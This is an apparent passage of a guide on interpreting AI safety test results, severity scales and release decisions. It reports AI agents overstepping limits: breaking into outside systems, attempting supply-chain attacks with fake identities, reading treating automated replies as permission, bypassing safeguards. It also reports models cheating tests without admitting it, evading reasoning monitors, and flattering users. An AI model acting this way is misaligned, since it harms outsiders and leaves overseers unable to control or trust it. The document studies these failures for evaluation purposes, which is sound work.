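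The review found much that live detection had missed. OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties by 25 September, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*, and the total later passed 100, according to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*. Models had bypassed access controls, used exposed login details, and posted messages on other people's websites that the owners then had to clean up. One agent gained unauthorised access to Australia's Medicare statistics portal on 18 June, but OpenAI did not discover this until 11 August, 54 days later.

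These figures are not enough to calculate a failure rate, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar events its live monitoring caught, and the notifications cover everything from security breaches to spam. In September OpenAI said it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face incident. Some of the activity may also have taken place where no monitor was running, since OpenAI expanded its coverage afterwards. More coverage would fix that, but if a monitor was running and failed to flag the activity, OpenAI would need a better detector.

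Outsiders found some of the activity without access to OpenAI's logs. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers noticed agents had made close to 30 edits to a high-school teacher's chemistry wiki between May and July. A public statistics page at Vanderbilt University showed agents requesting a single news page tens of thousands of times. Website owners can therefore find such problems in their own traffic records, but they need to know whom to tell.

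A retrospective search can also miss incidents. Anthropic scanned 141,000 evaluation transcripts and found three incidents, but missed a fourth that it disclosed later, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. Anyone who runs such a search should have people read a random sample of the transcripts the AI did not flag, and should keep the logs and search criteria to repeat the search when they learn of a new kind of incident.

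## Judging what a test result shows and how serious the problem is

The people who must act on a problem usually learn of it from a count, such as 60 of 200 false claims being paid, or from a single alarming transcript. They then have to estimate how often it will happen in use and how much damage it will do. It helps to make these estimates separately and then combine them. Otherwise a team can argue over whether a flaw is "serious" when one person means frequent and another means dangerous.

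### How much a clean test proves

Testers often report that they found nothing, and the value of such a report depends on how many times they looked. Suppose they run *n* independent trials and see no failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of a clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves reasonably open:

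*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The rule of three gives 3/*n* as the 95% upper bound on the true rate. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 5% of such tests would come out clean. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

After 300 trials with no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 1%. In a product with a million similar uses a day, a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures a day.

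| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Daily failures still possible at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

If a system passes all 300 trials, its true failure rate may be zero, but a system that fails one time in 200 would also pass all 300 about 22% of the time, so the bound is not a forecast of the true rate.

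The refund shop in the earlier example did not want to launch its agent if it paid more than 2% of false claims. By the rule of three, 150 trials without a failure are just enough to put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at 2%. If the agent pays one of 200 false claims, the observed rate is only 0.5%, but the upper bound is about 2.4%. The shop should therefore write down whether its 2% limit applies to the observed rate or the upper bound, because this agent meets the limit only on the observed rate.

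The arithmetic also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Testers often write ten scenarios and run each one 30 times, but more runs of a lost-parcel scenario won't show how the agent treats a forged photograph. If the flaw depends mostly on the scenario, the testers have something closer to ten trials than to 300, and the exact bound for ten clean trials is 26%.

### What changes when people can try again

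A customer who makes an honest request usually makes it once. Someone attacking the system can keep going, and then the relevant figure is the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a flaw can be exploited in 1% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The chance reaches 50% after 69 attempts and 95% after about 300. A developer who describes such a flaw as "99% blocked" is correct about single attempts, but that figure understates the risk if attackers can easily keep trying.

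Limiting the number of attempts can therefore help as much as improving the model. If the shop locks an account after five suspicious claims, about 5% of attackers will succeed in exploiting the 1% flaw. If each attacker has ten accounts, they get 50 attempts and about 40% of them will succeed, so the limit's value depends on how well the shop can detect accounts that belong to the same person.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent. Repeating a wording that always fails achieves nothing, while an attacker who learns from each refusal will succeed more often than the formula predicts. Success rates per attempt and success rates "within 100 attempts" are different measures, so comparing two products' figures is meaningless until someone has checked that both use the same measure.

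### AISI's 122 runs

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked seven models to break into simulated company networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took unauthorised actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to push for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

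Ten out of 122 is 8.2%. A common way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which works tolerably well for small samples and low rates. Where *r* is the observed rate and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are

(*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

which gives about 4.5% to 14.4%. Splitting the runs by model shows how little the overall figure means.

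| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |

No model in the table has a rate near 8.2%. That figure mostly reflects how many of the runs AISI happened to give to Mythos 5. The five models with no affected runs averaged fewer than nine runs each, far too few to call any one of them safe.

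Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because one run could influence the next. Agents left instructions and accounts on a public platform, and later agents found and used them. AISI counted 19 separate actions, but most were part of one agent's sustained effort. Dividing 19 by 122 to get a rate of 15.6% would be wrong because it would count one run many times.

Treating 8.2% as a product's failure rate would be a worse mistake. Applied to a million daily conversations, it would imply 82,000 attacks on strangers every day, which is plainly not happening. Almost no customer uses a model the way AISI did in this test. AISI deliberately connected the agents to the internet and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block this kind of activity. The agents worked for long periods on a difficult hacking task, and in some runs an error in the instructions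 made it appear that no permitted solution existed.

The figure is more useful to someone planning similar tests. If the conditions were the same and runs were independent, a batch of 20 would have about an 82% chance of including at least one such event. Even at 4.5%, the bottom of the interval, the chance would be 60%. An evaluator should therefore expect the behaviour and have containment in place before testing starts. The institute acknowledged that it had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and had not revisited that decision quickly enough.

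### The same question in a simulation

AISI then built a safer test, described in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Language models simulated the whole environment, so nothing an agent did could reach a real system. The cyber classifiers were again off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, a then-unreleased OpenAI model, completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-5.5 in none.

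Astra's rate is 4.6 times Sol's. The precision of that comparison depends on the number of runs, which the percentages don't show. If Astra's 29.2% came from 14 of 48 runs, the 95% confidence interval would be 18% to 43%. If it came from 140 of 480, the interval would be 25% to 33%. Anyone who quotes a percentage should also give the counts behind it.

Sol's rates of 6.3% in the simulation and 2.9% on the live internet do not show that the simulation exaggerates. The live sample was small, and its interval easily includes 6.3%. The two rates also measure different things, since the live figure includes any run with an unsanctioned action, successful or not, while the simulated figure includes only completed supply-chain attacks, which corrupt software that other people will install.

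Astra's figure is harder to interpret because the simulation answered the model's requests for permission automatically. Help Net Security reports that Astra often asked before attacking and was told to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The older models never asked. A real supervisor would presumably have said no, which might have lowered the figure. But loose instructions don't fully explain the behaviour. When the institute rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets.

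OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall, and significantly less likely to make unauthorised transactions, destroy data or get around controls in realistic browsing and office settings. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts from one of these simulations. Astra received 34 flags of severity three or higher across 54,218 tasks, about 6 in 10,000, and Sol received 73.

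Both sets of results can be right. Most office tasks have an ordinary solution, so an agent has little reason to break a rule. AISI's scenarios drew on earlier incidents and gave the agent a hacking goal that an attack might help it reach. A company should give more weight to OpenAI's results if it wants an agent to tidy spreadsheets, and to AISI's if it plans to run security tests with Astra. Neither set of results shows that Astra is safer or more dangerous than Sol in general.

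### What pushes a result up or down

A narrow interval only shows that a repeat of the same test would give a similar answer. The test itself may still be misleading.

Testers will underestimate what a model can do if they make too little effort to draw out its abilities. This effort, called elicitation, includes giving the model suitable tools, good instructions and enough computing time. AISI, working with the testing company Irregular, found that evaluators need large budgets to understand recent models' hacking ability. Budgets are usually counted in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. On one simulated network attack, models were still making progress as AISI raised the budget towards 100 million tokens.

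Changes to a model can overturn a negative result too. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview did not complete a simulated attack called Cooling Tower, but AISI reported that a later version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. A negative result should therefore be recorded as "this version did not do it, with this budget and these tools" rather than "the model cannot do this".

Ten attempts are also very few. On another simulation, AISI recorded 6 successes in 10 for the newer Mythos Preview and 3 in 10 for GPT-5.5. The intervals for those success rates are 31% to 83% and 11% to 60%. Two models that each succeed 45% of the time would differ by three or more successes in about one in four such comparisons. Larger test sets can leave the same doubt when the gap is small. The Decoder notes that the difference between GPT-5.5's 71.4% on expert-level cyber tasks and Mythos Preview's 68.6%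 is within the margin of error.

Switching off safeguards usually raises the rate of harmful behaviour. Testing without them helps show what a model could do if someone removed or defeated its filters, but not what customers will experience. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 2026) warns in its abstract that results with safeguards disabled do not reflect performance in public use. The best evidence for a release decision comes from running the same cases with and without safeguards, because the difference is an estimate of what the safeguards contribute.

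What a test result shows also depends on whether anyone was defending the network. That test used Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security settings and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The rule of three also works when every run succeeds, and 12 out of 12 puts the lower bound on the success rate at about 78%. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives several reasons this is not a success rate against real companies. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms, one built-in Windows protection was off, and the network had no real users or cloud services. On the other hand, a bigger budget or a human guiding the agent could have improved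 the results further.

When a model recognises a test, its results are harder to correct, because the error could go in either direction. The model might behave better because it suspects someone is watching, or attack more freely because it believes the victims are fictional. Help Net Security reports that AISI considers this awareness the main limitation of its Astra simulation. The live incident has the same problem. AISI wrote in its technical report, in a passage quoted by Willison, that it is unclear how far the model recognised that its targets were real people.

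Evaluators can make a test more realistic and then measure how often models still recognise it as a test. AISI built a tool for simulating realistic deployments. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in an AI laboratory, and how well the models could tell evaluation from real use. The researchers could read the full written reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not of GPT-5, so they had less evidence of what GPT-5 suspected. Written reasoning may also become less dependable as evidence. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade monitors that read their reasoning, although mostly in tests that instructed them to do so.

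A misconfigured test environment can make a result look more or less serious than it is. In Zero Energy, a fault in the router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking in from outside. The result therefore shows what the models can do after an attacker has gained a foothold, but is weaker evidence of whether they could gain one themselves. In four incidents that Anthropic reviewed, its evaluation partner's environment was connected to the open internet, although Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access. An agent that attacks a real website under those instructions may be reckless, or it may have believed what it was told. The outcome for the website is the same in both cases, but the agent's behaviour in the next test would depend on which explanation is right.

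A model can also pass without having the ability the test was meant to measure. AISI checked models for cheating, such as exploiting the test environment instead of solving the task, and every model it checked tried to cheat. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, so someone should read a sample of the successes as well as the failures.

Whoever reports a test result to decision-makers should include the test conditions. For the refund agent, an adequate entry would be "Version 3, filters on, 200 different false claims by four testers, 60 paid, 30%, 95% interval 24% to 37%; no claims with photographs". The note about photographs may be the most useful part, because the shop does not yet know how the agent handles false claims that include them.

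### Why the standard score for software flaws fits AI badly

Security teams usually rate a flaw with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which FIRST, an international association of response teams, maintains. Scores range from 0 to 10, where 4.0 to 6.9 is medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is high, and 9.0 or more is critical. The base score combines how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw with its effect on a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability.

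The refund flaw shows how this works in version 3.1, which many teams still use. A customer can exploit it over the internet, without special conditions, using an ordinary account and no help from a victim. CVSS gives these four facts the values 0.85, 0.77, 0.62 and 0.85. The customer can cause some false entries in the payment records, a low effect on integrity worth 0.22, and there is no effect on confidentiality or availability. The score is

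6.42 × 0.22 + 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 4.25

which CVSS rounds up to 4.3, or medium.

The score is the same whether the shop receives ten false claims a day or 2,000 in a weekend. It also can barely reflect the 30% success rate. A rater could mark the attack as high in complexity, which lowers the score to 3.1, but that field has only two settings and was designed for conditions outside the attacker's control. FIRST warns that the base score measures severity, not risk. Leaving out the success rate is tolerable for ordinary software, because an exploit that works once will often work again on the same version.

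The larger gap is in the kinds of harm CVSS covers, because it was built to score flaws that someone exploits in a machine. A chatbot can harm a user while working as built, for example by encouraging a delusion or giving a dangerous medical answer to an honest question. In such a case no data leaks, no record changes and the service stays up, so all three effects that CVSS measures are zero and the score is 0.0. Version 4.0, published in 2023, added a supplemental field for human safety, but filling it in does not change the base score.

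Severity also depends on the system around the model. An agent that follows hidden instructions in an email is a nuisance if it can only write summaries, but a serious danger if it can approve payments. Small flaws may also combine into a large one. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that in July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and at first thought attackers could not exploit them. The team then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent. The combination worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the systems available to the agent and impersonate the user on other websites. At that rate, two independent attempts would succeed at least once about 75% of the time. A severity rating should include its date and the reason for it, so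 that someone can revise it when a related flaw is found.

### What organisations use instead

Microsoft's AI "bug bar" uses descriptions instead of a formula. It groups flaws by what an attacker does, such as manipulating a model's responses, tampering with its training or extracting private data, and assigns one of four ratings from low to critical. For prompt injection, the rating depends largely on whether the attacker can reach another person's data or act in that person's name, and whether the victim has to click on anything. The descriptions are easy to apply to security flaws but help little with a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, which Microsoft generally treats as a content problem and handles separately.

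OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, has been developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System that builds on CVSS. Version 0.5, from 2025, gives an agent up to one point for each of ten features that can make a flaw worse, including autonomy, access to tools and memory. It averages the total with the CVSS score and then adjusts for known exploitation. If the refund agent scored 4 for its features, the average would be 4.15, barely below its CVSS score of 4.3. Averaging also lowers the scores of severe flaws in simple systems, since a CVSS score of 9.8 and a feature score of 2 average 5.9. A team using this version should keep the original CVSS score beside the new one.

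Developers tend to judge jailbreaks by how widely they work. In Anthropic's 2024 bounty for its safety filters, a jailbreak counted as universal only if it drew answers to all ten forbidden questions. OpenAI's biology bounty requires one prompt that works on five. These rules are good for deciding who gets the prize, but they don't distinguish a jailbreak that works on four questions from one that works on none. A fuller scale would also cover how useful the answers are compared with those from an unprotected model, how much skill the method requires and whether someone could post it for others to copy.

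OpenAI rates the behaviour of agents that overstep their limits by how a user would react. Severity three means misaligned behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. This captures a breach of trust that CVSS would miss, but the category is broad. Among the Astra cases listed by Socket, one agent used a service credential to read Slack messages and another changed a script to bypass a safeguard on a live system. The rating does not distinguish between these cases, though most companies would want to know which had occurred.

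NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to set their own severity scores for control incidents and near misses in advance. They suggest considering what the agent did and how far it affected internal or external systems. AISI took a related approach, assessing each of its 19 unsanctioned actions for potential harm. This was sensible because nearly all of them would have seemed trivial if judged by actual harm, including the one that a single alert maintainer stopped.

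### Three findings on one scale

The scale below is invented, but an organisation could adapt it in an afternoon. Each finding gets the highest rating it reaches in any column. The money column covers losses in a month.

| Severity | Money | People | Limits on the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Under $1,000 | Annoyance or wasted time | Agent breaks a rule but gains no access |
| Moderate | $1,000 to $10,000 | Distress, or help with harm that is easy to find elsewhere | Agent gains access to something harmless |
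| High | $10,000 to $1 million | Treatable injury, or exposure of sensitive personal data | Agent gains access to sensitive data or an outsider's system |
| Critical | Over $1 million | Death, or substantial help towards mass harm | Agent takes control that people cannot quickly recover |

Two competent people rate three findings. The first is that the refund agent pays 30% of false claims. The second is a jailbreak that gets a public chatbot to explain how to make a toxic gas in 1% of attempts. The third is that an office agent used a login it had come across to open a payroll folder in 2 of 400 test runs. It changed nothing, and the records were dummies.

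| Finding | First rater | Second rater | Where they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | Moderate: ten false claims a day cost $7,200 a month | High: 2,000 in a weekend cost $48,000 | How many people will try |
| Toxic gas | Critical: somebody could die | Moderate: a library book has the same instructions | How much the answer adds |
| Payroll login | Low: no real data was exposed | High: in real use the records would be real | Whether to rate what happened or what could have happened |

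The first two disagreements are about facts, so reading the scale more carefully would not settle them. The shop can estimate the number of false claims from its own fraud records. A chemist can compare the chatbot's answer about the gas with public sources and judge whether it would help someone without training. A safety team without a chemist should record the disagreement and find a chemist, instead of compromising on a rating of "high".

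The payroll disagreement is about the rule. The scale should tell raters to consider the worst plausible outcome in real use, which would make the finding high. "Plausible" needs a limit, because raters can imagine a catastrophic outcome for almost any flaw. A useful test is whether the rater can describe the steps from flaw to harm without assuming a second failure for which there is no evidence.

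An organisation can check how much its raters disagree by having two of them separately rate the same 20 old findings. Suppose they agree on 14, or 70%. If both rate most findings "moderate", they might have agreed on 40% by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this: (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so 0.5 suggests that the rating descriptions need examples.

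### From two estimates to one priority

To rate likelihood, the team can estimate the probability that the harm will happen at least once in the next month. Below 5% is low, 5% to 50% is medium, and above 50% is high. This table then gives the priority, with 1 the most urgent.

| Severity | Low likelihood | Medium likelihood | High likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| High | 3 | 2 | 1 |
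| Moderate | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Low | 4 | 4 | 3 |

With ten false claims a day and a 30% success rate, the refund flaw is practically certain to cost money this month, so the first rater gives it priority 2. The second rater thinks a rush of 2,000 claims is more likely than not once word spreads, and so gives it priority 1.

The office agent opened the payroll folder in 2 of 400 runs, or 0.5%. If the company gives it 50 similar tasks a month, the probability of at least one repeat is about 22%, which rates as medium. However, the 95% interval for the true rate is 0.14% to 1.8%, so the monthly probability could be between 7% and 60%. If the severity is high, the finding is priority 2, or perhaps 1 if the true rate is near the top of the interval. The rater who called the severity low would have made it priority 4, so the missing rule about potential harm affects the priority more than the uncertainty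 in the test does.

Severity and likelihood have to describe the same event. Somebody who tries the jailbreak 100 times has a 63% chance of obtaining the instructions, but the probability that someone then dies is far lower, so the 63% should not be combined with the critical severity of a death. The first rater should therefore combine critical severity with low likelihood, and the second should combine moderate severity with high likelihood. Both arrive at priority 2, so the team can start work before the chemist has replied.

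Some organisations number the severity and likelihood levels and multiply them, which is quicker but treats the labels as quantities. A frequent annoyance (low severity, high likelihood) might then score 1 × 3, the same as a rare leak of medical records (high severity, low likelihood) at 3 × 1. Where the harm is purely financial, the shop can do better by estimating the loss in dollars, at $24 for each expected false claim.

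The table never puts a critical harm below priority 2, however unlikely it seems, because few teams can run enough tests to show that the harm is rare enough for a lower priority. After 3,000 trials without a failure, a developer can only say that the failure rate is probably below 0.1%, which could still mean up to 1,000 failures a day if the system is used a million times a day.

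## Deciding what to do about a test result

Priorities help a team choose what to work on first, but somebody still has to decide whether to release the product, to whom and on what terms. It is better to set the rules for that decision early, because by the week before a launch everyone knows the test result and who will be angry about a delay.

### From a limit to a signature

The people in charge should write the limit down before anyone runs the test. For the limit to be usable, they need to specify what counts as a failure, how many runs the testers will do, whether the limit applies to the observed rate or to the upper bound of the interval, and how many attempts the team gets. Suppose an agent truly fails 1.5% of the time and the limit is an observed rate of 1%. The agent will pass a 400-run test about 28% of the time by luck. A team allowed five attempts has an 81% chance of passing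 at least once without improving the agent.

The result then goes to the decision-maker with its interval and the test conditions. The decision-maker usually has more choices than "launch" and "don't launch", and several of them work well together.

| Option | When it fits | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The result meets the limit as written | The residual risk that somebody accepted |
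| Add safeguards | Something outside the model can block the harm | Failures that get past the safeguard |
| Limit access | Harm grows with the number or kind of users | The same failure rate, among fewer or better-known users |
| Retrain | The behaviour turns up in many settings and filters miss it | A changed model, so old results no longer apply |
| Delay | Better evidence or a fix is close | Users who wait, or who use something worse |
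| Pause training | The model could do harm before any release | Lost time, and a half-trained model to keep secure |
| Withdraw | The harm is already reaching users | Damage already done, and users who relied on the product |

One named person should be responsible for the decision. A committee can advise, but if eight people approve a launch, each can later say that they relied on the other seven. The person responsible should have the authority to delay the launch and should not earn a bonus for launching on time. In a small company, that person may have to be the owner.

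Finally, the decision-maker signs a short statement of the residual risk. The statement makes it harder to claim afterwards that nobody knew of the risk, and it gives the next team something to check, but it does little to reduce the risk itself.

### Two failures in 400

In 2 of 400 test runs, the office agent from the severity example opened a payroll folder with a login it had come across. Suppose this was the second test, and the company had set a limit of 1% for runs in which the agent uses a login nobody gave it. In the first test, an earlier version did so in 12 of 400 runs, or 3%, with a 95% interval of 1.7% to 5.2%. The whole interval was above the limit, so there was no reasonable case for releasing that version.

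The developer then retrained the agent, and the new version failed in 2 of 400 fresh runs, or 0.5%, with an interval of 0.1% to 1.8%. The estimate is below the limit and the upper bound is above it, so the outcome depends on which of the two the rule uses.

| Decision rule | First test | Second test | What the company must do now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate no higher than 1% | Fails | Passes | Release |
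| Upper bound no higher than 1% | Fails | Fails | Hold the release and test or fix further |
| Observed rate no higher than 1%, upper bound no higher than 2% | Fails | Passes | Release to a small group and monitor it, if the rule ties this weaker pass to a pilot |
| Assume the limit is exceeded unless the test rules it out | Exceeded | Not ruled out | Apply every safeguard meant for an agent above the limit |
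| No failures at all | Fails | Fails | Hold the release |
| Lower rate than the previous version | No comparison | Passes | Release |

Requiring zero failures and requiring only an improvement are both poor rules. An agent that fails once in a thousand runs would fail a zero-failure test of 400 runs about a third of the time, and the easiest way to pass is to do fewer runs. Under the second rule, an agent whose failure rate fell from 30% to 5% would be approved.

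Under the upper-bound rule, the company would need about 330 more runs with no further failures to bring the upper bound below 1%. If the true failure rate is 0.5%, the chance of 330 runs without a failure is only 19%. A better plan is a new test of 1,600 runs in which the agent may fail up to eight times, though an agent with a true failure rate of 0.5% would still pass only about 59% of the time. The company has to decide whether the protection of a strict rule is worth holding back some good products.

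Where the harm is financial, the company can calculate whether to release or wait. Suppose each failure costs $5,000, the agent does 50 tasks a month, and each month of delay costs $3,000. At a failure rate of 0.5%, the expected loss is $1,250 a month, so the company should release the agent. At 1.8%, the expected loss is $4,500, so it should wait. The two costs are equal at a rate of 1.2%, and the company could sensibly have used this calculation to set a limit of about 1%.

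The financial cost of exposing salaries is harder to estimate, and the exposure can't be undone once colleagues have seen them. I would block the agent from the payroll folder at the file-system level, whatever its test score, and run a pilot under the third rule. The signed record could look like this.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision | Pilot with 20 staff and about 200 tasks, payroll folder blocked |
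| Evidence | Version 5, 2 failures in 400 runs, 0.5%, interval 0.1% to 1.8% |
| Rule | Observed rate up to 1% and upper bound up to 2%, written before the first test |
| Residual risk | Agent may open other folders with a login it finds: one case expected in 200 tasks, perhaps four |
| Objection | Security lead wanted 1,600 runs first |
| Accepted by | The head of operations, by name |
| Ends | After three months, or at once if the model changes or the agent opens a sensitive folder |

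Companies are most likely to omit the entry for when the acceptance ends. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets Californian and European law, similarly requires OpenAI to document why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might no longer hold.

### How OpenAI turns a score into a decision

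OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a longer version of the same process. It sets two thresholds in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model that reaches "High" significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. A model that reaches "Critical" creates a new kind of threat, so it needs safeguards even during development.

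In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or automatically find and exploit flaws that matter in practice. It reaches Critical if, with tools but no human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. It also reaches Critical if it can carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

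The process starts with automated tests, for which OpenAI has chosen scores that suggest a model may have reached a threshold. Staff collect the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a body of internal leaders. The group can decide that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper research such as expert red-teaming. If the model has crossed it, a Safeguards Report sets out how the harm could happen, how well each safeguard works and what risk remains. The group then recommends deployment, more evaluation, or stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

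OpenAI must review the model after a bad score, but no score alone decides the outcome. The framework calls for "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. This is reasonable because tests can easily mislead, but it is much harder for outsiders to check than a limit like "no more than 1% in 400 runs". The decisive standard is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and careful people could disagree about that.

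The framework also leaves out most of the harms that ordinary companies worry about. In it, OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The legal framework has a lower threshold, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A refund agent that loses $48,000 and a chatbot that flatters its users are both far below either threshold.

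### GPT-4o and the testers' doubts

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later and restored the earlier version.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's own account, describes how the company decided to release a new version of its model. The automated tests looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so it had no measurement to support their doubts. The company gave more weight to the positive measurements than to the testers, and later called this the wrong decision.

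User approval was particularly weak evidence here, since people often enjoy flattery. OpenAI also thought the flaw was partly caused by a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened other signals that kept sycophancy in check. Users' liking for flattery may therefore have helped create the flaw and then hide it in the trial.

OpenAI said that it would in future treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even where it could not measure them well. A company can apply this by delaying a launch whenever two experienced testers independently object to a product's behaviour, until someone has tested for the problem and reported how often it occurs. Even a vague objection is a good reason to delay for a short test, though a poor reason to cancel the product. For sycophancy, the test could take a day or two, with testers giving the old and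 new versions a few hundred bad plans and counting how often each version praises them.

### When nobody can rule a threshold out

Tests of dangerous ability often provide better evidence that a model is safe than that it is dangerous. A model that fails easy questions about laboratory work probably can't guide a novice through making a weapon, but one that answers them may still be unable to do so, because real laboratory work involves much more. As models improve and pass the easy tests, the developer loses its evidence of safety before it has any good evidence of danger.

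In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, including filters aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and stronger security against theft of the model. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, the company had not established that the model crossed its threshold for help with such weapons, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. Two months later, OpenAI took the same approach to biology with ChatGPT Agent.

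This is the fourth rule in the office agent's table. It suits cases where the harm would be very large and the safeguards impose fairly little burden. It also removes much of the incentive to argue over a borderline result, because the company applies the safeguards either way. OpenAI also argues for caution because any single round of testing gives only a lower bound on what a model can do.

The rule also has drawbacks. Filters block some honest chemists and security staff, and a company that always says "we cannot rule it out" may stop trying to find out. A precautionary classification should therefore come with a deadline for the developer to complete the harder tests or explain why it has not.

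### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level

OpenAI applied the same principle to Astra in August 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that early results were too strong for OpenAI to rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI described the assessment as preliminary but paused any work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It compared this with its preparations in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High level in biology.

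Later tests removed the doubt. With production safeguards off, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5%, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*. The Critical definition concerns unknown flaws, so a perfect ExploitBench score alone would not meet it. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws during testing, and it broke into a hardened browser in expert-led tests. OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), making it the first model to reach that level.

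OpenAI released Astra two days later. It had concluded that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI’s Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold. Here’s why it matters*. A limited group of organisations got access first, and paying ChatGPT users and developers got it over the following days. The widely available version helps with defensive work such as reviewing code for flaws, but refuses to write a working demonstration of an attack. Approved participants in Daybreak, OpenAI's cyber-defence programme, can use Astra for authorised security testing.

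Staging access this way gives up some benefits. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would stop some agencies and businesses from finding weaknesses in their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice-president, said the extra measures might "sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* reports. OpenAI also restricted access to GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model it likewise rates Critical. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that selected security teams and partners received it first.

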